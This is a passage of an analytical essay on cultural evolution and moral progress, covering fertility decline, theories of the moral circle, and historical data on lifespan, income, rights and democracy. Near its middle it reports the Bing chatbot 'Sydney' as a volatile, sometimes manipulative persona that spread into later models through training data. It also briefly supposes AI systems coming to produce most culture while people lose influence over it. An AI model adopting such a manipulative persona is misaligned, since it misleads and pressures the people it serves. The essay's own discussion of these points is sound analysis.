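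Variety protects against shared mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each culture has a 1 in 2 chance of adopting some ruinous norm in a given century. A single world culture would face that same chance, but the chance that ten independent cultures all adopt the norm is 1 in 1,024. Selection also stops small errors from adding up. In the random walk described earlier, the typical distance from the starting point was 0.25 after 250 years and 0.5 after a thousand. If selection removed a tenth of any departure from the adaptive value every decade, the typical distance would level off at about 0.11.

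This theory casts doubt on many admired modern values. Societies honour activists who push for changes, and Hanson says these changes mostly have little to do with survival. Other changes may be a return to forager tastes that farming cultures had suppressed. He lists more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, religion and self-control. In *Staying Like Foragers* he credits Boehm's work on egalitarian bands, on which Cofnas also relies, as one source of related ideas. *Abstraction Worsens Drift* adds that modern people inherit abstract ideals more than specific rituals. Each learner has to work out from other people's behaviour what an ideal such as freedom means, and infers something slightly different, so copying introduces more errors.

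In the autumn post *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, Hanson (2026) imagines giving a large group of elites from 1700 today's technology, wealth and factual knowledge. If they would soon hold modern attitudes, he argues, people today could claim little credit for superior moral insight.

### Falling fertility

Hanson came to this theory through birth rates. Standard models of economic growth imply that innovation stops when population declines, so he looked for the causes of low fertility and found about half a dozen cultural trends that all lowered it. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, Hanson (2026) calls the decline the clearest example of a maladaptive cultural trend, because healthy species do not shrink in times of peace and plenty.

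The decline in fertility is well established. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, report that fertility is below replacement in nearly all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and at or below one child per woman in South Korea, Singapore and China. Global fertility has probably fallen below replacement for the first time, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026).

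Hanson expects that, if current trends continue, the world's population and economy will peak and then shrink, while insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, which have been doubling every twenty years, come to dominate. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish would number about 400 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. Hanson admits that the projection is naive but thinks it more likely than any other equally specific scenario. It assumes that the Amish will keep having large families, and that their children will keep staying in the community, even as the world changes greatly.

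The forecast about innovation is also uncertain. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a mostly sympathetic critique by Hanson's interviewer, points out that the economist Charles Jones says the results of his model of a shrinking population are "not a forecast". Boyd, one of the founders of cultural evolution theory, thinks universities and laboratories have made discovery less dependent on population size. He would worry more if there were only 100,000 people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

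Hanson considers two compatible explanations for low fertility. Old habits may no longer suit new conditions, because contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children and pensions replace children as support in old age. Cultural evolution may also have become too weak to correct such mistakes, which would let them last longer. Hanson asked five language models how much longer, and the middle estimate was about 5.5 times as long, so a mistake that once took 50 years to correct would now take 275. The number is a guess, because the models had no measurements of past correction to work from.

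Other researchers explain the fertility decline without drift. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) describes research with Patrick Norrick that attributes the decline to modernity, which makes childlessness cheap and a third child expensive. Kearney and Levine conclude that parenthood has become less central to adult life as norms about work, gender and leisure have changed and people have gained other things to do. Their "shifting priorities" are cultural, as Hanson's theory requires, but people may be choosing what suits them.

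Purely random drift has trouble explaining why the trends all lower fertility. If six cultural trends were independent and each was equally likely to raise or lower fertility, all six would lower it only 1 time in 64. Hanson recognises that this shared direction needs explaining. A return to forager tastes could explain it, but so could modernity. Low fertility is therefore much better evidence that birth rates respond to something modern societies share than that selection has failed.

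### Whether being adaptive is good

Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean leaving descendants rather than living well. A commenter on *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether drift might be good, since women voting and a black president would have horrified people in 1500.

Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that "maladaptive lineages go away". People can't achieve anything through their descendants unless they have some. This is a serious point about the distant future, because a society that values open inquiry will not preserve it by dying out if its neighbours don't share that value. But although survival is necessary for this kind of influence, that doesn't make more adaptive values better. Ideas can also outlive the families that held them, because people learn from teachers and books as well as from parents.

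Another critic, in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal societies, selection has worked as it should. Hanson's stated fears, such as the loss of liberality and centuries with little innovation, reflect the values of the culture he calls maladaptive. His interviewer notices a similar circularity, in that Hanson wants to save some modern values from selection, yet blames resistance to selection for endangering them.

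The fears may still be reasonable, since someone who values liberal societies for the lives they make possible has good reason to want them to last. But restoring the old kind of selection would destroy much of what makes them worth saving. Hanson says that reviving poverty, war and disease might help, though the harm would be severe. In October 2026 he wrote that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than "mass death and fragmentation". On his account, the process that kept peasant cultures viable in 1700 worked largely through the deaths of people in failing ones, and the great gains in health and wealth came as that process weakened.

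## The case that progress depended on favourable conditions

Some writers accept that people's lives and their treatment of outsiders have improved, but think the improvement depended on conditions that could end. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), argue that people extend moral standing to outsiders when they feel secure and withdraw it when they feel threatened. Kulveit and colleagues think culture has been tolerably good for people because it has always needed people to carry it.

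### Security and the moral circle

Buchanan and Powell compare hostility to outsiders to the armour of water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect the chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so it is a net benefit only where predators are common. They think hostility similarly protected early human groups from raids and disease but deprived them of trade, marriages and alliances, so natural selection should have favoured people who could be hostile or friendly depending on the signs of danger around them.

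Buchanan and Powell think three conditions favoured hostility towards outsiders for most of prehistory. Resources were so scarce that sharing them with another group was dangerous. Groups had no markets or security arrangements that would let them cooperate peacefully. Strangers might carry unfamiliar diseases, or take from the group without contributing. Where these conditions have eased, people can more safely sympathise with outsiders, which is why Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good".

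Some evidence that progress depended on favourable conditions comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a stranger a share of a sum and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people from societies with developed markets tended to make fair offers, while people from societies without them often made very unequal ones. This suggests that norms about strangers vary with circumstances. It doesn't establish that markets made people fairer, since fair-minded people may also find it easier to build markets. Treating a possible trading partner fairly is also very different from granting rights to someone with nothing to trade.

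The timing of moral progress also fits this view. Condemnation of slavery and concern for animals became widespread at roughly the time productivity took off in Britain and western Europe, though many other things changed then too. Bad times provide stronger evidence. Racism and xenophobia tend to increase in severe economic downturns, and distrust of outsiders grows in war zones and failed states. Outbreaks such as Ebola have led people in rich countries far from the disease to support harsh policies towards immigrants.

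Buchanan and Powell claim only that security is necessary for inclusion, not that it is enough. Their claim is therefore consistent with Huemer's example of aristocrats who were rich and safe but still oppressed everyone else. It also allows for a delay between a change in conditions and a change in morals. For example, herders from lawless regions, where a man had to answer theft with violence, settled much of the American South, and their code of honour long outlasted the conditions that had made it useful.

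### How the circle shrinks

If insecurity makes people hostile, inclusion should decline when danger returns. Buchanan and Powell add that the danger need not be real, because people respond to what they believe. Leaders who gain from hostility can therefore produce it by starting a conflict that brings back actual scarcity and fear, or by persuading people that an outside group threatens them.

Ordinary habits of thought make the persuasion easier. Young children sort people into groups and assume that members of a group share a hidden essence. Adults who hear that one member of another group did something violent tend to conclude that the rest would do the same, but they don't generalise this way from a kind act. Buchanan and Powell attribute this difference to conditions in early human societies, where wrongly trusting a stranger could be fatal, while wrongly avoiding one meant only a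 lost opportunity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that trusting a dangerous stranger costs 100 and avoiding a harmless one costs 1. If p is the probability that the stranger is dangerous, avoidance is the better bet when:

100 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This holds whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. People who inherited a psychology suited to such odds would turn hostile on very weak evidence. A demagogue would only have to convince them that outsiders might be dangerous, not that they probably were.

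Demagogues also use institutions that people already trust. A manual for schoolteachers in Nazi Germany told them to teach the Golden Rule but make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Eugenicists described people with supposedly bad genes as a spreading disease that would destroy civilisation, and argued that such an emergency justified overriding individual rights, as a plague justifies quarantine. In *Précis*, a later work, Buchanan (2020) extends the point to everyday politics, where tribal thinking makes ordinary disagreements look like emergencies in which the usual moral limits don't apply.

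False beliefs about danger can become self-fulfilling. The leaders of Germany, Italy and Japan in the 1930s held that nations must dominate or perish, and that each had to control its own raw materials. By acting on these beliefs, they wrecked the institutions that had supported peaceful cooperation, and the world became nearly as dangerous as they had imagined. Their opponents' standards fell too, and the Allies bombed German and Japanese cities.

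Even so, Buchanan and Powell see dehumanising propaganda as a "back-handed tribute" to earlier progress. Propagandists need to tell people that their neighbours are vermin only because most people already think that human beings deserve basic consideration.

The role of belief makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. Eugenics flourished in some of the richest and safest countries in the world, so the theory can explain it only by threats that people imagined. The Great Depression hit the United States about as hard as Germany, yet only Germany turned to fascism. Buchanan and Powell could point to differences in propaganda and institutions, but someone who looks for a frightening belief after a regression will nearly always find one. They reply that philosophers of science no longer treat falsifiability as the gold standard, and that critics would have to show that the theory fails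 to explain most moral progress and regression. A theory that can appeal to either real or imagined danger can easily pass that test. A better test would measure people's fears first and then check whether their treatment of outsiders changed as predicted.

Another objection, from Sauer's *Butchering Benevolence* (2019), is that if people need peace and prosperity before they can care about outsiders, such concern will be out of reach in poor and violent societies, where it would do the most good. He would rather build institutions that get people to cooperate however they feel about one another, and weaken the learned disgust that many people feel towards marginalised groups. But a country in a civil war will also struggle to build institutions such as courts, so his proposal only reduces the problem.

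Buchanan and Powell themselves describe continued progress as "not inevitable or perhaps even probable", partly because people stop noticing gains they have come to take for granted. In a review of the book, Brownstein and Kelly are surprised that it contains so little about climate change, which could bring back real scarcity and also frighten people who remain safe.

### Why they doubt that cultural evolution is enough

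Buchanan and Powell don't think cultural evolution can explain the growth of inclusion by itself. Competition between groups favours norms that make a group stronger, but they point to several modern norms that don't. Laws against cruelty to animals are expensive to enforce and do nothing for the material interests of the people who support them. Many countries spend heavily on people with severe disabilities, who may be unable to repay the help or to make trouble if they don't get it.

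The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggests that wider moral concern has become prudent because technology gives the poor and oppressed new means of violent retaliation. Buchanan and Powell answer that the harms of global inequality still fall mostly on the poor, and that Kitcher's explanation does not cover concern for animals.

They think copying is also an incomplete explanation. Conformity can make a common norm more common, but it cannot explain how the norm first became common. Saying that inclusive norms spread because people came to approve of them does not help, since that approval is what needs explaining. To complete the explanation, they propose "open-ended normativity", the capacity to examine and revise moral norms even when doing so reduces one's reproductive success. In their view, a bad norm can help a group survive and a good one can weaken it, so a norm's validity "often fails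 to track" its evolutionary success.

Brownstein and Kelly reply that theories of cultural evolution already include deliberate reasoning, under the name "guided variation". People purposefully alter what they have learned, and selection then sorts the results. They add that a reform that may look sudden, such as British abolition, relied on knowledge, norms and institutions that cultural evolution had built up over thousands of generations.

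Much of this dispute depends on how broadly one defines cultural evolution. If it means competition for survival or descendants, Buchanan and Powell have a good case against it. If it includes every way in which people adopt, drop and pass on norms, then reflection is part of it. A society that abandons a cruel practice after considering its victims is responding to their interests, and so is tracking them. But people have presumably been able to reflect for a very long time, so this ability doesn't explain why they widened their concern so late. Buchanan and Powell need security to explain the timing.

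The conditions that favour inclusion may harm people in other ways. Brownstein and Kelly cite a study of more than 1.5 million people in 166 countries, which found that strong social relationships were "virtually necessary" for being very happy. They suspect that the large states and global markets under which inclusion spread have weakened families and local communities. If so, some of the gain in moral inclusion came with a loss of welfare.

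### Culture's need for human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether culture gives people what they want, rather than who has moral standing. They describe two ways in which culture's dependence on people has helped it do so. Useful variants, such as recipes, crafts, money and methods of settling disputes, help their carriers survive and prosper, which leaves more people to pass them on. Variants that ruin a community tend to vanish with it when it loses out to others, though this only limits how harmful a variant can become.

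A simple model shows how much this limit protects people. Imagine a community whose numbers would otherwise stay constant. In each generation a custom costs it a share d of its members, and each remaining member recruits r outsiders on average. The number of people who follow the custom then changes by this factor:

growth per generation = (1 − d) × (1 + r)

The custom spreads if the result is above 1. The table uses invented numbers, with r fixed at 0.2.

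| Share of members lost (d) | Growth factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | Grows 20% per generation |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | Grows 8% per generation |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | Shrinks 40% per generation |

In the model, a custom that destroys half the community each generation soon disappears, but one that destroys a tenth still spreads. The model also counts only lost members, so a custom that makes people miserable without killing them or driving them away has a d of zero, and nothing slows its spread. Foot-binding, for example, lasted for centuries in one of the world's most populous societies.

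Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection is imperfect, and add that harmful customs often last because they bring a compensating benefit. They also recognise that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it. The modern Western idea that individual freedom is central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to people in many earlier cultures. A culture could therefore satisfy its members partly by teaching them to want what it provides. They think we can still study how cultural patterns affect welfare, though this claim is easier to accept for health than for freedom.

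Their most important qualification is that by "alignment" they mean how well a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively, which leaves open whether the system is just. A society in which most people wanted to keep slaves might count as fairly well aligned, depending on how much weight the slaves' own wants received. The argument therefore supports a claim about people's wants, but is little evidence about moral progress.

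Culture's dependence on people also cannot explain why the gains came so late, since culture has always needed human carriers. If Hanson is right that failing cultures now hardly ever disappear, the limit on harmful customs was weakening just as lives improved most. Dependence on people may have kept culture from becoming much worse, but the improvement must have had another cause. Kulveit and colleagues mention one possible cause, which is that people can deliberately steer culture through education and criticism. This is close to Buchanan and Powell's open-ended normativity.

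### Which condition can history test?

The two theories predict different kinds of failure.

| | Buchanan and Powell | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | People are secure and believe that they are | Culture needs people to create it and pass it on |
| What depends on it | Moral standing for outsiders | Culture that gives people roughly what they want |
| If it fails | People turn against outsiders, but may recover when security returns | Harmful variants can outlast the people they harm, and people may lose the means to correct them |
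| Past failures | Many, in wars, slumps and epidemics | None |

Either condition could fail while the other held. If AI systems came to produce and spread most culture while people stayed rich and safe, Buchanan and Powell's theory would give no particular reason to expect cruelty to outsiders. Kulveit and colleagues would still expect people to lose influence over how their culture changed.

Security has varied enough for historians to compare safe periods with dangerous ones, but culture has always depended on people to carry it, so they can't make a similar comparison there. As Kulveit and colleagues say of society's reliance on human labour and thought, "we have never seen its absence". They also note that researchers often lack an outside reference point for measuring how well a social system is aligned. History could have looked much the same if empathy and reflection would have restrained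 culture even without this dependence. The past therefore gives little evidence either way about what would happen if culture no longer needed people.

The theory can be partly tested, because customs spread in different ways. A custom that passes mainly from parents to children dies out if it leaves families without surviving children, while one that spreads among strangers can keep gaining new followers. If the theory is right, customs passed down in families should on average do less damage to survival. A custom that spreads among strangers still depends on other people having children, as celibate groups show. The Shakers, an American sect that gave up sex and marriage, dwindled from several thousand members to a handful when converts stopped coming. Catholic monasteries have lasted for well over a thousand years because families outside them kept supplying recruits.

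Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a cultural variant that relies partly on machines. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began presenting itself as "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative character. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating. The case therefore shows that machines can help preserve a cultural variant, but it does not yet show that a variant can thrive without human interest.

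## Do lifespans, incomes and rights show a steady gain?

The theories so far all assume there is a trend to explain, but the figures for it come from records that vary widely in age and quality. English parish clerks began recording burials in 1538. Pollsters began asking national samples about their happiness only in the 1940s, and governments in sub-Saharan Africa still register only a small minority of deaths.

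### How long people live

Most published figures give period life expectancy. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* defines this as the number of years an average newborn would live if, at each age, it faced the death rates of the year it was born in. The United Nations (2024) estimates that world life expectancy fell to 70.9 years during the Covid-19 pandemic, but this is not a forecast for babies born then, because they will live most of their lives after the pandemic.

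Child deaths have a large effect on life expectancy at birth. In a village where 30 of every 100 children die at age one and the other 70 live to 60, it would be (30 × 1 + 70 × 60) ÷ 100, or about 42, although nobody dies near that age. If only 5 in 100 died at age one, life expectancy would rise to about 57, even though adults would still die at 60.

In 1950, babies under one accounted for far more deaths worldwide than any other age group. By 2023, the largest group was people aged 80 to 84, with about twice as many deaths as babies. These estimates come from *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025), part of the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates deaths and illness in every country.

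Life expectancy also rose for older children and adults. In England and Wales, a five-year-old in 1841 could expect to live to 55 and a fifty-year-old to 71. Those ages are now about 82 and 83, according to Our World in Data's *It's not just about child mortality, life expectancy increased at all ages* (2020).

The United Nations estimates that global life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to 73.3 in 2024. The GBD estimates for 1950 are higher, at 51.2 years for women and 47.9 for men, but the GBD's 2023 estimate of 73.8 for both sexes combined is within a year of the UN's. The two groups disagree more about 1950 because fewer countries kept good records. Even in 1975–79, governments registered only about 30% of the world's deaths. In 2015–19, they registered about 60% of deaths worldwide but only 6.5% in sub-Saharan Africa.

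Researchers fill these gaps by asking mothers about their children and adults about their siblings, and fitting a statistical model to the answers. The results can change a lot. The latest GBD estimates of death rates at ages 5 to 14 in sub-Saharan Africa are on average 87% higher than those in the edition whose data ended two years earlier. The model also uses income, schooling and fertility to predict deaths where records are thin, so using the estimates for such countries to show that development saves lives is partly circular. But no plausible error could cancel a worldwide gain of around 25 years in life expectancy.

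Records from before 1950 are much patchier, and only a few countries, mostly rich ones, have nearly complete death registers from that period. Riley (2005), in *Estimates of Regional and Global Life Expectancy, 1800–2001*, pieced together regional averages from more than 700 sources. Our World in Data uses these averages for its estimate that world life expectancy was 32 years in 1900.

England has one of the longest life expectancy series because historians have reconstructed its population from parish registers. Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006), in *The Determinants of Mortality*, put English life expectancy at 37 in 1700 and 41 in 1820. It was still 41 in 1870, after the half-century of fastest industrialisation, and then rose to 50 in the first decade of the twentieth century. In one reconstruction they cite, life expectancy was the same in 1600 as in 1820, with a low point in 1750.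 A chart that starts in 1750 therefore shows early progress that, measured from 1600, was only a recovery, with no net gain until after 1870.

The choice of starting year matters even for recent data. The World Bank's series, which FRED, an American data service, publishes as *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for the World*, rises from 50.9 years in 1960 to 55.3 in 1962. Much of that rise came from the end of the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward in China. HIV later reversed decades of gains in parts of Africa. Cutler and colleagues noted in 2006 that life expectancy in some countries there was lower than in 1950.

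The world has so far recovered from each of these disasters, but progress has recently slowed. Deaths of children under five have more than halved since 2000, to 4.9 million in 2024, but WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) reports that the decline has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. In the United States and Canada, death rates among people in their thirties rose by about half between 2011 and 2023, according to GBD figures. Longer lives also include more years of illness. Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026) puts healthy life expectancy at 62.8 years in 2023, still 0.4 years below its 2019 level.

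### Income or knowledge?

People in richer countries live longer, but rising incomes don't explain the whole gain in life expectancy. The demographer Samuel Preston tested the role of income in 1975 by plotting countries' life expectancy against their income per person. The resulting Preston curve climbs steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. If income were all that mattered, countries would move along a fixed curve as they grew richer. Instead, the curve has moved upwards, so people now live longer than people with the same income used to.

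This gives a way to divide up the gain. Let L₀ be the old curve and L₁ the new one, and suppose income rises from y₀ to y₁. Then:

total gain = [L₀(y₁) − L₀(y₀)] + [L₁(y₁) − L₀(y₁)]

The first bracket is what higher income would have added on the old curve, and the second is what the shift of the curve added. Preston estimated that income accounted for only about 15% of the gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. In a country that gained 20 years, that would be 3 years from income and 17 from everything else. Cutler and colleagues note that China in 2000 had about the income of the United States in the 1880s, but the life expectancy of the United States in 1970.

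The economic historian Leandro Prados de la Escosura extends the comparison in *Health income and the Preston Curve* (2022). He finds that life expectancy kept rising between 1920 and 1970, although average incomes stagnated or fell in many countries for part of that time, and he credits advances in medical knowledge. In a VoxEU summary covering 112 countries, he reports large shifts of the Preston curve in 1913–1950 and 1970–2015 and mild ones in 1870–1913 and 1950–1970.

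But the shift includes every cause other than income, so calling it "knowledge" is an interpretation. Preston found in later work that an extra 10 percentage points of literacy went with about two more years of life. *Education and Health* (2018), by the demographers Lutz and Kebede, compares schooling with income as an explanation of the curve. Schooling and medical knowledge probably work together, since a mother who can read a leaflet on boiling water benefits more from the discovery that germs cause disease. People with more money may also benefit sooner. *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* reports that the curve there shifted most among people with high incomes, especially men.

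The importance of knowledge would help explain why the gains came so late. From the sixteenth to the eighteenth centuries, English aristocrats lived no longer than everyone else, though they presumably ate better. They could not buy clean water or a cure for an infection, because nobody knew how to provide either.

### Did people copy what worked?

Medical knowledge saves lives only if people act on it. If they took up vaccination and hygiene because they saw that these prevented disease, the rise in life expectancy is good evidence that culture tracks human interests.

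Inoculation is the clearest case. People in China may have practised variolation, giving healthy people matter from smallpox patients' scabs, as early as the tenth century. It reached Europe from Turkey in the early eighteenth century, and enslaved Africans brought it to the American colonies. When smallpox struck Boston in 1721, about 14% of people who caught it naturally died, compared with 2 or 3% of those the physician Zabdiel Boylston inoculated. An angry mob opposed him, but the comparison helped to win people over. If inoculation had killed a larger share of people than natural infection did, it would presumably have died out in Boston.

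Clean water spread less directly. In 1854 the London physician John Snow compared the customers of two water companies and found that cholera killed many more of those whose water contained sewage. Officials were slow to believe him. Parliament paid for London's new sewers after the hot summer of 1858, when the stink of the Thames became unbearable and most people still thought bad smells caused disease. When cholera returned in 1866, it mainly hit an eastern district that the sewers did not yet fully serve. Londoners had built the sewers for a partly wrong reason, but they could then see that the sewers worked.

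Most cities chlorinated their water only after scientists accepted the germ theory in the 1880s and 1890s. Engineers and officials copied the practice on behalf of residents, who rarely had a choice. This still counts as tracking human interests if the officials would have stopped had more people fallen ill.

The number of lives these measures saved is less certain. Cutler and colleagues cite an estimate that water purification explains half the fall in American mortality in the first third of the twentieth century. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, reanalysed the data and found a much smaller effect. Vaccines introduced since the late nineteenth century also did little to lower American death rates. Apart from tuberculosis, most of the diseases they prevent already caused few deaths by the time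 the vaccines were introduced, and those diseases account for only about 3% of the total decline in mortality. Vaccines mattered far more in poorer countries. Shattock and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, estimate that vaccines have saved 154 million lives since 1974, more than half of them by preventing measles.

Nutrition is the main rival explanation for the early gains. The physician Thomas McKeown pointed out that deaths from tuberculosis fell by 80% before doctors had any effective treatment, and concluded that people resisted disease better because they ate better. Robert Fogel, an economic historian, credited food with nearly all the decline in mortality from the late eighteenth to the late nineteenth century. But if food mattered that much, well-fed aristocrats should have lived long, and they did not. Disease also causes malnutrition,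 since children with repeated diarrhoea absorb less of what they eat. Copying therefore explains an important part of the rise in life expectancy, and probably a larger part after 1870 than before.

### Incomes, heights and happiness

Incomes have risen more than lifespans. The Maddison Project, a group of economic historians, estimates that average world income rose fourteenfold, from about $1,100 a year in 1820 to $15,000 in 2018, in 2011 prices. Several rich countries have done much better. The economist Deirdre McCloskey calls this growth the Great Enrichment. In England, where estimates go back to 1270, income per person had only about doubled in the four centuries before 1700.

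Historians build these figures from records of harvests, wages, rents, taxes and trade, which are sparse for most of the world before 1820. They then adjust for prices, which is difficult when the goods have changed. The banker Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that cheap antibiotics would probably cure today. Antibiotics did not exist then, so a price index cannot measure how much more income he would have needed to buy them. Average income also doesn't show how income was distributed, and researchers disagree about how many people remained poor.

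Heights give a separate check on living standards, because children grow less if they are hungry, ill or overworked. The evidence comes from skeletons and the records of armies, prisons and schools. People in most of Europe are now at least ten centimetres taller than in the mid-eighteenth century, but the increase was not steady. Costa and Steckel (1997), in *Long-Term Trends in Health, Welfare, and Economic Growth in the United States*, found that men born in the United States around 1890 were about four centimetres shorter than those born around 1830, even though income per person had risen greatly. British heights also seem to have fallen for part of the nineteenth century.

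Some of this decline may come from who joined the army. Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, argue that as civilian wages rose, tall and healthy men took better jobs, leaving shorter men to enlist. Average height among recruits could then fall even if the population's did not. Zimran (2019), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, corrected for this and still found that Americans had become shorter. England's flat life expectancy between 1820 and 1870 also suggests that the harm was real, because burial records don't depend on who enlisted. Industrial societies grew richer for about two generations while many of their members became no healthier. Cutler and colleagues attribute this mainly to the spread of disease in crowded, dirty cities.

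It is also unclear how much happier people became. *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (Easterlin, 1974) found that richer Americans reported being happier than poorer ones, but that Americans on average had become no happier as the country grew richer. One explanation is that people judge their income against their neighbours', so a raise makes someone happier only if their neighbours don't get the same raise.

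Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, used data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied and found no income above which the benefit stops. In their account, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. If a doubling adds 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a fourteenfold rise, or about 3.8 doublings, would add about 2.3 points. But going from $1,000 to $2,000 would add as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, so the gain from a country's later growth could easily be too small to detect in a survey.

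Easterlin replied that happiness and income rise and fall together in booms and slumps but not over longer periods. In China, average life satisfaction was no higher in 2010 than in 1990, although income per person had at least quadrupled. Stevenson and Wolfers accept that the United States is an exception to the pattern they found. The evidence that income makes people more satisfied is stronger across countries than within a single country over time, and the differences between countries may partly reflect better government or health.

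Neither side can say much about 1800, because no one ran surveys then. Surveys also miss the largest gain, the fall in child deaths, because they only cover people who survived.

### Votes, executions and same-sex relations

Rights are easier to date than to measure. The table gives some landmarks for three of them.

| Right | Early examples | Later examples | A reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for women | New Zealand 1893, Finland 1906 | France 1944, Switzerland 1971 | New Jersey let some women with property vote from 1776, then stopped in 1807 |
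| No death penalty | Venezuela 1863, Costa Rica 1877 | France 1981, South Africa 1995 | The Philippines abolished it in 1987, restored it in 1993 and abolished it again in 2006 |
| Legal same-sex relations | France 1791 | England and Wales 1967, India 2018 | A court in Trinidad and Tobago struck down the ban in 2018, and a higher court restored it in 2025 |

Women can now vote in nearly every country that holds national elections. Amnesty International counted 16 countries that had abolished the death penalty for all crimes by 1977 and 113 by the end of 2024. But about 65 countries, a third of the United Nations' members, still punish consensual same-sex relations, and Mali and Burkina Faso recently made them a crime.

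These dates overstate how steady the change was. A chart that counts countries by the year they first gave women the vote can only go up, even if a later government stops holding elections. The law can also change more than people's lives do. Soviet women, for example, gained the vote early but had only one party to vote for.

Countries did not adopt these reforms independently, either. France's revolutionaries left sodomy out of their penal code in 1791, and Napoleon's conquests and prestige carried French law across much of Europe. Britain banned same-sex relations in India in 1860 and used similar laws elsewhere in its empire, and many former colonies still have them. Imperial power thus spread tolerance in some places and persecution in others. Women's suffrage spread more by imitation. Many new states included it in their first constitutions after other countries had made it normal.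 This fits both the view that people copy good institutions and the view that new governments copy whatever makes them look respectable.

### Democracy by country and by person

Democratic rights have the most detailed record of any rights. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks over 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries on matters such as censorship, fair elections and the independence of courts. Its data go back to 1789. It combines the ratings into a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1.

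*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that democracy for the average person is back at its 1978 level. At the end of 2025, 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies and only 7% in liberal democracies, where elections are fair and courts and legislatures effectively limit the government. Over ten years, freedom of expression had worsened in 44 countries and improved in 11. Yet the world had 87 democracies, up from 36 fifty years earlier.

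The average country has lost less ground than the average person, and is back only to 1995. The two averages differ because one counts each country once and the other counts each person once:

country average = sum of scores ÷ number of countries

population-weighted average = sum of (score × population) ÷ total population

Suppose nine countries have 10 million people each and a tenth country has 910 million. The small countries become more democratic and the big one less so.

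| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each small country | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Score of the big country | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Country average | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Population-weighted average | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Something similar has happened in the real world, where India, Indonesia and the United States have all become less democratic. Nord and colleagues prefer the population-weighted average because they don't think gains in small countries make up for losses in large ones. This is reasonable for measuring how many people enjoy rights. The country average is arguably better for judging whether cultures tend to adopt democracy, since each country makes its own decision, although countries also influence one another. Democracy has declined on both measures, by 30% from its 2003 peak for the average person and by 10% from its 2012 peak for the average country.

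The shares of people in each category are more fragile, because one large country can change them a lot. India has about 18% of the world's population, so if V-Dem counted it as a democracy, the share in autocracies would fall from 74% to about 56%. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, which alone lowered the share of people living in one by about four percentage points. Many countries are also close to the line between democracy and autocracy. Allowing for measurement error, Nord and colleagues think there could be between 74 and 95 democracies.

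Experts' ratings may have become gloomier too. Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) found little evidence of a global decline in democracy using more objective signs, such as how often rulers lose elections. But rulers can weaken courts and newspapers long before they lose or cancel an election. In the United States, V-Dem's scores for elections have stayed stable while those for limits on the president have collapsed. Objective counts would therefore miss some of the damage. Even so, the evidence for a decline is stronger than the evidence for an exact return to the 1978 level.

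### How far back the trends go

Life expectancy is the steadiest of these series. It has risen with few long interruptions since about 1870 in England and since about 1900 worldwide. Where earlier records exist, they mostly show it rising and falling. World income has risen greatly since 1820, with a long interruption between the world wars. Heights fell in some industrialising countries before recovering. The three legal rights have mostly moved in one direction, but most countries adopted them within the past hundred years. Democracy has grown and shrunk in waves. Happiness surveys cover less than one lifetime.

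Combining the series can hide these differences. In *Human Development in the Age of Globalisation*, Prados de la Escosura combines health, schooling, income and liberal democracy into a single index and finds large gains since 1870, especially between 1913 and 1970. Those years include two world wars and the rise of fascism and Stalinism. The index still rose because life expectancy contributed most of the gain.

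Lifespan has improved the most steadily, and nearly everyone wants a longer life, while few powerful people lose when others live longer. A dictator can chlorinate the water without risking his position, and may welcome healthier soldiers, but a free press could force him from power. Knowledge about germs also survives a change of government more easily than an independent court does. The record is therefore better evidence that societies keep useful discoveries than that they keep rights that limit the people in charge.

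## Has violence declined?

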